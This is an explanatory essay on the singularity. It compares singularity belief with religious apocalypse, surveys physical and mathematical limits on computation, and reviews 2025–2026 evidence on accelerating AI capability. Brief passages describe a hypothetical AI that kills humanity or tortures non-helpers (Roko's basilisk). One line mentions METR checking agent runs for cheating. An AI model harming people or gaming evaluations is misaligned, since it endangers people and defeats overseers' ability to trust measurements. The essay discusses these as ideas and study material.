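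The parallels about death and new bodies are specific enough to be interesting. Others, such as the event happening at a specific moment, prove little, because the same is true of a solar eclipse. The article also says that both beliefs rest on faith, but Kurzweil extrapolates from data. His extrapolation may be poor, but it is still an inference from evidence rather than faith.

A closer parallel is Hal Lindsey's bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey inferred from a saying of Jesus about "this generation" that the end could come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Like Kurzweil, he expected the transformation within a generation and divided it into stages that people could know in advance. Both accounts end with a change in matter. Lindsey writes that Christ will loosen the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth,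 while Kurzweil expects intelligence to reorganise matter so that it can compute.

Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about whether God or people will bring about the change they expect. Lindsey thought that technology mostly magnifies human wickedness and that only God can rescue people from the result. Kurzweil expects people to build the technology, and if anything like a god appears, it will be a product of that process. Many Christians would find that idea offensive. The pastor Rick Warren, whose books have sold even better than Lindsey's, calls the wish to become a god Satan's oldest temptation. From this point of view, the singularity is a rival to the Christian hope, even if the two look similar from outside.

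### Fear of death and the wish for meaning

Much of the evidence about Kurzweil's motives comes from Kurzweil himself. According to Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, he eventually conceded "Yes" when asked whether he considers AI to be his religion. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has described his work as a "spiritual quest". He has also kept boxes of his father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day use them to recreate his father, who died in 1970. In *The Singularity Is Near*, however, he denies that he was looking for a substitute for traditional faith. He says he began to study trends in technology because, as an inventor, he needed to know when the parts for his inventions would be ready. Both accounts may be true, since he could have started with a practical question and later become attached to the answer.

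Some former believers say that the singularity replaced the religion they had lost. The philosopher Émile P. Torres grew up in an evangelical family, left the faith and took up transhumanism. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres later left that movement too and became a fierce critic of it. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn writes in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) that she studied theology at a Bible college, lost her faith, and became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She later recognised in it the promises she had given up.

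These accounts are credible about their authors, but people who came to the idea uneventfully rarely write memoirs about it. Jeremy Nixon makes a wider claim. He is a co-founder of AGI House, a San Francisco house where many early researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI gathered. In a New York Times report quoted in the New Savanna blog post *Building a machine God* (2026), he said he had met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology, many of them after growing up with books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*. This is one man's impression, though he was well placed to form it.

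Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, fits this view less well. In a passage written in a personal capacity and reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), she says that she prays, that religion might be true, and that "the work is what made the search urgent". If AI satisfied her religious needs, she would have no reason to look elsewhere, but building it seems to have created a need for religion.

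A believer in the singularity can also accept the claim about motive without embarrassment. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion who ran a programme at the US National Science Foundation, argued that religion offers psychological compensation for things people cannot have, such as freedom from death. He thought technology would provide those things and religion would then disappear. On this view, Christians and transhumanists want the same thing for the same reason, but disagree about whether God or technology can provide it.

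Some critics think power explains more about predictions of the singularity than faith does. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who push the story that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. A person could tell that story for commercial advantage without believing it, so this explanation competes with the religious one.

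### Lines of descent

The historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997) makes the broadest case that technological expectations like the singularity descend from religious ones. According to The New Atlantis, Noble argues that a particular strain of Christianity saw technology as a way to reverse the effects of the Fall. He begins in the early Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers came to believe that the practical arts could help recover the perfection Adam had lost. He follows the idea through Roger Bacon and the founders of English science to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

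For the earlier centuries, Noble can quote inventors and scholars who openly gave religious reasons for their work. His case is harder to make for AI, because most of its founders were not religious. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, dismissed the soul as a refuge for lazy thinkers, yet expected people to transfer themselves into machine bodies when their own wore out. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* comments that in such cases "the theology may disappear, but the structure persists". A critic who claims that Minsky's idea came from religion would have to show a religious source as well as a similar structure, because an atheist who thinks the mind is a kind of machine could reach the same idea independently.

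Two religious thinkers had ideas much closer to the singularity. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all its ancestors from the dead, and to settle other planets to make room for them. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was joining human minds into a single thinking layer around the earth. He expected this to end in union with God at what he called the Omega Point.

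Teilhard has a documented link to transhumanism through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term in 1957. Huxley was Teilhard's friend and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. But Huxley was a humanist with his own long-standing interest in directing human evolution, so it is hard to say how much he took from Teilhard. He was also a eugenicist, and Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace today's AI ideologies to eugenics as well as to religious hopes. Ali, in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises Geraci for overlooking race.

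Fedorov's influence is clearest in Russia. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray describes Bolsheviks who hoped that science would conquer death, some of whom helped to preserve Lenin's body. Gray says on Five Books that Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* had a profound effect on him, and in *Black Mass* (2007) he treats modern revolutionary politics as a continuation of Christian hopes for the end of history. *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley* (Rushkoff, 2018) proposes a route from Russia to California, through American and Soviet New Age thinkers and spiritualists who met in the 1980s in the hope of preventing nuclear war. These meetings could have spread the idea, but Good had published his argument for an intelligence explosion long before then.

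Comparing Japan with America is a rough way to test whether religion shapes what people expect from machines. Geraci reports that when Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he said nobody could be sure they would ever be conscious. In Shinto and Buddhism, objects can be sacred as they are, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcomed robots into ordinary life without Moravec's story of escape from the body. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and America differ in many other ways. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity.

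Palladium's history also complicates the view that fear of AI is inherited from Christian apocalypse. It reports no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would end civilisation, and none in the late nineteenth century except for a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Christianity had a far stronger hold on Europe then than now, so if the fear came mainly from religion, it should have appeared earlier. The invention of nuclear weapons seems a simpler explanation for its timing.

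### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its stated purpose was to develop and promote a "Godhead" based on AI, which its members would worship. He told Wired in 2017 that he did not know what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. At the end of 2020 he closed the church and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. He announced a revival in 2023.

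Critics can cite Levandowski as someone who said openly what others only imply. But he had to add worship and a church to the prediction, which suggests that the prediction alone was not a religion. He also seems to have reasoned from the forecast to the worship, whereas critics who appeal to motive or descent suppose that the religious impulse came first and produced the forecast. The church attracted few followers even in Silicon Valley, where many people shared his forecast.

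### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), attacks what he calls an ideology of technological salvation. He says it reduces every problem to a technical one, is profitable for the companies that promote it, and promises its believers an escape from all limits, including death. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, also argues that plans such as settling Mars are unworkable, so his case rests on more than the likeness to religion.

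In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) wrote that much of SpaceX's pitch to investors depends on the claim that the industry is about to create "omniscient and omnipotent" beings. SpaceX made this pitch in the share offering that briefly made Elon Musk a trillionaire. Maréchal complained that commentators treat the conclusions of this belief as settled fact while ignoring its stranger tenets. Her complaint about the commentators is fair, but "omnipotent" is her word for what the companies expect, and neither Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine nor Clark's definition of the singularity requires omnipotence.

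In November 2026, The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* called the company's share prospectus the closest thing the industry's belief system has to "a written creed". In the prospectus, Anthropic predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy and have a greater impact than industrialisation or electricity. The Nation's writer finds the document's tone reverent and the company's leaders sincere: "They seem like believers." However, an economic prediction is unusual in a creed because the coming years will show whether it is true. The writer also concedes that most investors are betting on market share and not on "Anthropic's theology".

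Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, anticipated this criticism in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he warned that it was dangerous to think of practical technological goals in religious terms. In the same essay, which the National Catholic Reporter quotes, he looks forward to "the defeat of most diseases" and to billions of people being lifted out of poverty. Critics may reasonably answer that his hopes are just as large without the religious language.

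Some people in the industry also use the comparison against their opponents. The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, as saying in a 2025 interview that Silicon Valley's secularists were "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart with AGI". A year later, according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he called the fear that AI will cause human extinction a "doomsday cult" and blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation. Sankar added that these prophecies dated from the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing", but Good had tied human survival to an ultraintelligent machine in 1965. Palantir sells AI software, so Sankar has a commercial interest in calming the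 public.

Sankar uses the comparison with religion to argue for putting AI to practical use, while Maréchal and Torres use it to argue against the race to build AGI. It can be used in both arguments because it does not imply anything about what people should build.

### Believers who expect disaster

Many people who expect superintelligence also expect it to kill everyone, and defenders of the prediction consider this the clearest difference from religious hope. Geraci writes that in the ancient apocalypses, God has preordained the victory of good. Kurzweil is almost as confident, since he regards the singularity as inevitable and welcomes it. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and that "only law can prevent extinction". Unlike most prophecies, his prediction describes an outcome that legislation could prevent.

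This belief isn't apocalyptic in Geraci's own later terminology. In an excerpt that ThePrint published from a book on AI in India and the United States, he calls Hollywood's disaster films "eschatological", because they show the world ending without the better world that apocalyptic believers expect to follow.

Torres answers that AI pessimists and the accelerationists who want to build AI as fast as possible belong to one faith, divided by a "clash of eschatologies". Both camps imagine that humanity could spread through space and escape death, but they disagree about whether it is safe to try now. Torres thinks visions of AI catastrophe echo the Last Judgment. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two camps to quarrelling denominations. The anthropologist Beth Singler found both "existential hope" and "existential despair" in her fieldwork, online and in person, among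 transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence. Despair alone does not distinguish these groups from religious ones, since Christians have feared damnation as well as hoped for heaven.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's work, objects to Torres's grouping. Brennan told Religion News Service that the investor Marc Andreessen, who favours rapid development, expects AI to be about as transformative as the internet, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to give people immortality and unlimited wealth. If Brennan is right, Andreessen hardly believes in a singularity at all, and Torres has counted him as a follower of a religion whose central belief he rejects. But Brennan's description of the safety advocates also supports Torres's comparison with religion, because everlasting life and total destruction are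 the two outcomes that Christians have traditionally expected.

The likeness to the Last Judgment is still loose, because God judges each person according to what they deserve, while an AI that killed everyone would kill its opponents along with its builders. The closest parallel is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell" in The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. The idea frightened some readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, but he banned discussion of it, which suggests that he did not regard it as doctrine.

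Some versions of the comparison are loose enough to fit almost any danger. An outline of apocalyptic stories, published by the Social Science Research Council, includes a stage of divine intervention and gives scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second as a secular equivalent. By that standard, a space agency's work tracking asteroids would also fit the outline.

The pessimists' belief also weakens the claim about motive. Fear of death might lead a person to believe in a machine that will make people immortal, but it gives no reason to believe in one that will kill them. The wish for meaning could still explain some of the pessimists' belief, because working to save a world they think is in danger gives them an important job. Critics would need to show that this wish led to the belief rather than followed from it.

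A March 2026 post on the blog New Savanna points out a further difference, which gives the critics more reason to worry. Earlier millenarians, such as the Millerites, American Protestants who expected Christ to return in 1844, could only wait for the event they predicted. Many of the people who predict a singularity are trying to build the machines that would cause it, and investors who believe them are paying for the data centres.

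## What physics and mathematics rule out

Physics and mathematics limit what any machine could do. Physicists can calculate several of the physical limits without knowing how future computers will work, and most of these are far above what today's machines can do. Mathematics may be the tighter constraint, because some problems short enough to state on a page could take more computation than the observable universe could have performed in its history.

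### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer that erases a bit, a single 0 or 1, must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit exists because, at the level of individual particles, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. An erased bit is 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the information about its earlier value must survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

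Computation itself has no minimum energy dissipation, because Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 applies only to erasing information. John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least that much energy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains why this was wrong. A NOT operation swaps 0 and 1, so it is reversible and need not produce any heat. An AND operation gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information and must produce some heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations alone.

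### How far a 2026 chip is from the limit

The chip company NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre of its Rubin processors performs 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 25 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A single processor uses almost the same energy per operation, if it draws the 2.3 kilowatts that Tom's Hardware reported from an unofficial source.

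This comparison makes the chip look less efficient than it is, because one operation involves many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that a multiplier for 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch in each operation. Each time a transistor switches, it must also use at least ten times Landauer's minimum, and perhaps a few hundred times, or random heat would flip too many bits. Fetching one bit from memory takes even more energy, about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, as much as 33 arithmetic operations on 16-bit numbers.

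Ho and colleagues simulated the combined energy use of switches and wires. Their central estimate is that chips of the present kind could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 300 times the efficiency of the Rubin data centre, though the estimate could easily be off by a factor of five. They report that graphics processors have been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 300-fold improvement would take about 22 years, and each operation would still use about 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy.

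That ceiling comes from a type of chip, not from physics. Today's circuits waste nearly all the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Reversible circuits could recover much of it. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for designing them, explains that a circuit can send charge back to its source only if it also un-computes the result that the charge represents. This requires extra wiring, and halving the energy an operation uses roughly doubles its duration.

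A reversible computer would still have to erase its errors, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit, known as Landauer's limit. It would also have to run very slowly to approach this limit. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that a system reaches the limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time dissipates more energy.

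The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) measures the energy used per token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces, and puts current AI hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum. Each token takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, so much of this larger gap comes from the number of operations. Better software might reduce that number, but nobody knows how few operations a token needs.

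### The one-kilogram computer

Quantum mechanics limits speed as well. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a fully distinguishable one. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ operations per second.

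Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs proportionally slower. A Rubin processor performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second, about 34 orders of magnitude fewer.

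Nobody could use such a laptop. Lloyd compares its memory, at more than half a billion degrees, to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) adds that only systems in a narrow class of quantum states can run at exactly the maximum speed. For a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus, Lloyd gets about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This is still more than 10²³ times the speed of a Rubin processor, but he warns that there is no guarantee anyone will reach the limits he calculates.

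Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that his laptop could actually store about 2 × 10³¹. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small, with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, that it would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

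The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a computer can work together, because no signal between them can travel faster. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's ten-centimetre laptop, and in that time each bit could flip about ten billion times. A signal would take about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and about 100,000 years to cross one the size of our galaxy. Kurzweil's universe that "wakes up" therefore could not think as a single fast mind, though it could contain many fast minds.

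The age of the universe limits how much computation it could have performed. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd considers all the matter within the horizon, the boundary of the region from which any signal could have reached us since the Big Bang. If all this matter had computed at full speed since then, it would have performed about (t/t_P)² operations, where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Lloyd puts the total at about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. He drops many constants, so the figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

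*Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, argues that because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, no single civilisation can ever reach most of the universe's matter and energy. A civilisation can therefore do only a finite amount of computation in the future, comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past. Unless physicists are wrong about the acceleration, intelligence would need other universes to grow past every finite level, as Kurzweil hopes it will.

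Because of these limits, growth models in which capability becomes infinite must fail at some point. But the limits would not prevent the early stages of an intelligence explosion, since a machine could outthink every human being and still be dozens of orders of magnitude below Lloyd's laptop in computing power.

### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly report, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the tester on the second program's own code. The second program would run forever if the result was "stops" and stop if the result was "runs forever". The tester would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of problem undecidable.

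A program that could tell whether any given program eventually stops would be very useful. For example, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could search for an exception and stop when it finds one, so knowing whether that program stops would settle the conjecture. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent someone from proving Goldbach's conjecture in another way.

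The theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat. An observer can therefore find out whether any machine that people can build will ever stop, but the wait may be too long. With 400 bits, enough to store about fifty letters, it could be as long as 2⁴⁰⁰ steps.

### Searching 2⁴⁰⁰ possibilities

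Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and those that also belong to NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Most experts believe that P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, is smaller than NP, which would mean that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that P is smaller.

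A problem might consist of 400 yes-or-no choices and a long list of rules such as "A or B or not C". A computer can check in an instant whether a given set of choices obeys all the rules, but there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, possible sets. Even if each check took a single operation, trying them all would take more than twice the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates as the most the observable universe could have performed in its history. His ultimate laptop would need about 10⁶² years. The uncertainty in Lloyd's figure hardly matters, because seven more choices would multiply the work by 128.

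A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need far fewer steps, roughly the square root of the number of possibilities, or 2²⁰⁰ in this case. If the ultimate laptop could take these steps one after another at its full rate, it would finish in about 94 years. With 800 choices, however, it would again need 2⁴⁰⁰ steps. Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that no quantum algorithm can do better than the square root unless it uses the structure of the problem.

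In practice, people use a problem's structure, and Aaronson notes that known methods solve some of these rule-list problems quickly but fail on others. People can also often settle for a good answer. An engineer laying cable, for example, would accept a network 2 per cent longer than the shortest. Aaronson also tested the folklore that a soap film between two glass plates will form the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, which is an NP-hard problem to solve. With three or four pegs it usually did, but not always, and it failed more often with more pegs.

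The problems that arise in practice may also be easier than the worst case. Aaronson suggests that proteins fold quickly because evolution selected those that do. If someone designed an artificial protein to represent a hard puzzle, we would have no reason to expect it to fold as reliably. A machine could therefore design medicines based on natural proteins without being able to predict how every possible protein folds.

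Approximation also has limits. A nearly correct key will not decrypt a message, and for some problems even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. If each rule names three different yes-or-no choices and is satisfied when at least one goes the way it specifies, tossing a coin for every choice satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Mathematicians have proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some set of choices satisfies every rule.

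### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where δ₀ is the initial error and λ sets how fast it grows. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate then gains about twenty days, and making them a thousand times better again gains only another twenty. Real weather is harder to forecast than this, because errors in the smallest details grow fastest, and meteorologists often put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superintelligence with perfect software would face the same difficulty. Quantum uncertainty would prevent it from measuring the atmosphere exactly, and *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* treats Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ as a limit on what anyone could predict even in principle.

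Chaos restricts forecasting much more than it restricts engineering. Pilots can fly aircraft that are too unstable for a person to control unaided because a computer measures the aircraft's motion and corrects it many times a second, so it never has to predict more than a moment ahead.

### Is intractability a law of nature?

Deutsch holds that only laws of nature make anything unachievable, so on his view, if NP-complete problems are intractable, some law must make them so. Aaronson proposes that physicists might come to treat this intractability as a principle of physics, like the rule that no signal can travel faster than light.

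Some object that such a principle would mean only that a task takes a very long time. Aaronson replies that the second law of thermodynamics is similar. The molecules in a box will eventually gather on one side by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with their number. Others object that statements about ever larger problems have no bearing on the real world. For them he offers a version with specific numbers, which is that no physical procedure can take any network of 10⁸ points and decide within 10⁸⁰ seconds, even with two-thirds reliability, whether it contains 10⁷ points that are all linked to one another.

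Some physicists already argue from the principle that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems quickly. In *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*, Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026) show that if matter obeyed quantum mechanics but gravity did not, the difference between two almost identical quantum states could grow quickly enough for a computer to solve these problems fast. They take this as evidence that gravity is quantum. The argument is only as strong as the principle, and *On the mathematical structure of quantum models of computation* (2020) states that nobody knows whether some physical process could solve these problems quickly.

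Deutsch thinks that knowledge exists only if some process created it. Because of this principle, he regards a scene in one Star Trek film as showing the true paradox of time travel. Time travellers give a company the formula for a material that the company was going to invent, so it is unclear who invented it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson presents the intractability of NP-complete problems as the counterpart of Deutsch's principle in computer science.

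But part of the barrier is pure mathematics. If P is smaller than NP, that is true under any laws of physics, just as 13 coins can't form a rectangle with several equal rows in any universe. Aaronson therefore divides his principle into a mathematical claim about what known kinds of computer can do and a physical claim that nature offers no exponentially faster way to search blindly. Deutsch could count the physical claim as a law of nature. Aaronson shows that a computer in a universe that allowed time travel could solve NP-complete problems quickly, even though the mathematics would be the same there.

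If intractability is a law of physics, Deutsch's dichotomy still holds, but the claim of reach covers less than it seems to. Humans and machines could still achieve everything physics allows, but physics would not allow a machine, however intelligent, that finds the best answer to every large design problem. If intractability is a truth of mathematics alone, the claim of reach has to be changed to "everything that physics and mathematics allow", a small change that most of its supporters would accept.

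If NP-complete problems turn out to be quickly solvable, the claim about how far technology could advance becomes much stronger. A computer could quickly find any proof or design that it could quickly recognise as correct, so people could discover nearly everything that physics permits.

Without a fast method for solving a hard puzzle with 400 choices, a computer may have to try combinations with no clue that it is getting closer. It could print the right answer immediately, but finding that answer reliably might take more computation than the universe can supply.

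### Four promised technologies

Several of the technologies that people associate with the singularity turn out to be more than one promise:

| Status under known physics | Technology |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | Faster-than-light travel; a life with no end at all |
| Permitted | Building some materials molecule by molecule; ending ageing |
| Unknown | Machines that can build any stable arrangement of atoms; uploading a person's mind |

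Relativity rules out faster-than-light travel because the energy needed to accelerate an object grows without bound as it approaches the speed of light. Aaronson lists the principle that signals can't travel faster than light among the deepest in physics. The equations of general relativity allow shortcuts through space, but keeping one open would take matter with negative energy, and nobody knows whether enough of it can exist.

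Living cells already do a kind of molecular manufacturing when they assemble proteins one building block at a time from genetic instructions. Lloyd sees no physical reason why a computer could not store one bit per atom. The larger promise is a machine that could put atoms into any stable arrangement. Cells do not show that this is possible, because they make only what their chemistry allows, and there may be no workable way to build some stable arrangements.

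Nothing in physics requires bodies to age, and some animals, such as the freshwater polyp Hydra, show little or no sign of ageing in the laboratory. But even a person who never aged would not live forever if Krauss and Starkman are right. They point out that if consciousness involves processing information, a finite amount of future computation limits the future of consciousness.

Bekenstein's bound implies that an object with the mass and size of a human brain contains at most about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits, so a complete description of a brain would be finite. If thinking is computation, as Deutsch argues, a computer could in principle run a mind from such a description. But quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state exactly, so a scan could capture a mind only if the mind doesn't depend on the brain's exact quantum state. Most proposals for uploading assume it doesn't. Even if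 the simulation were perfect, no one could tell from the known laws of physics whether the copy was conscious or whether it was the same person.

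## Whether AI is getting better faster and speeding up its own development

The laws of physics leave AI room to improve for a very long time, but they do not determine how fast it will improve. By late 2026, several measures showed AI capabilities rising faster than they had before 2024. Outside evaluators had also concluded that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers cannot check most of the evidence for the second conclusion.

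### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

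METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes an average of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, checks the results for cheating, and fits a curve. In a standard form of such a curve, the chance that a model completes a task that takes people a time t is

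p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR found a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete about 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and reach 90 per cent reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. An employer who wanted to hand over work without checking it would care more about the 90 per cent horizon than the 50 per cent one.

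The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and can be scored automatically. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. The people METR times lack context, so an employee who already knows the software might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its trend. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

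| Model | When METR added it | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The table covers at least three doublings in thirteen months, though METR changed its tasks during that time. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set (METR 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide, and the estimate for GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214.

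In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new data, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave roughly four. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for one that doubles every four months and 3.3-fold under the original trend.

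METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Once the model completes nearly all the tasks, one faulty task can move the estimate by many hours. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the margin of error extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The longest-running series is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most to the claim that AI is getting better faster.

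### Indexes and saturated tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because Epoch AI can add harder tests to it as models improve. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. So progress in the best publicly known models sped up once and has since been steady. Steady progress on this index is still rapid growth by other measures because, as with a chess rating, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

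Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally, by fitting several curves to the history of four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On this explanation, progress sped up because developers found a better way to train and use models, not because AI was speeding up its own development.

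Progress can look more dramatic on individual tests. In one, an AI system must use the code and data behind a published scientific paper to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored too high for the test to distinguish better models from worse ones.

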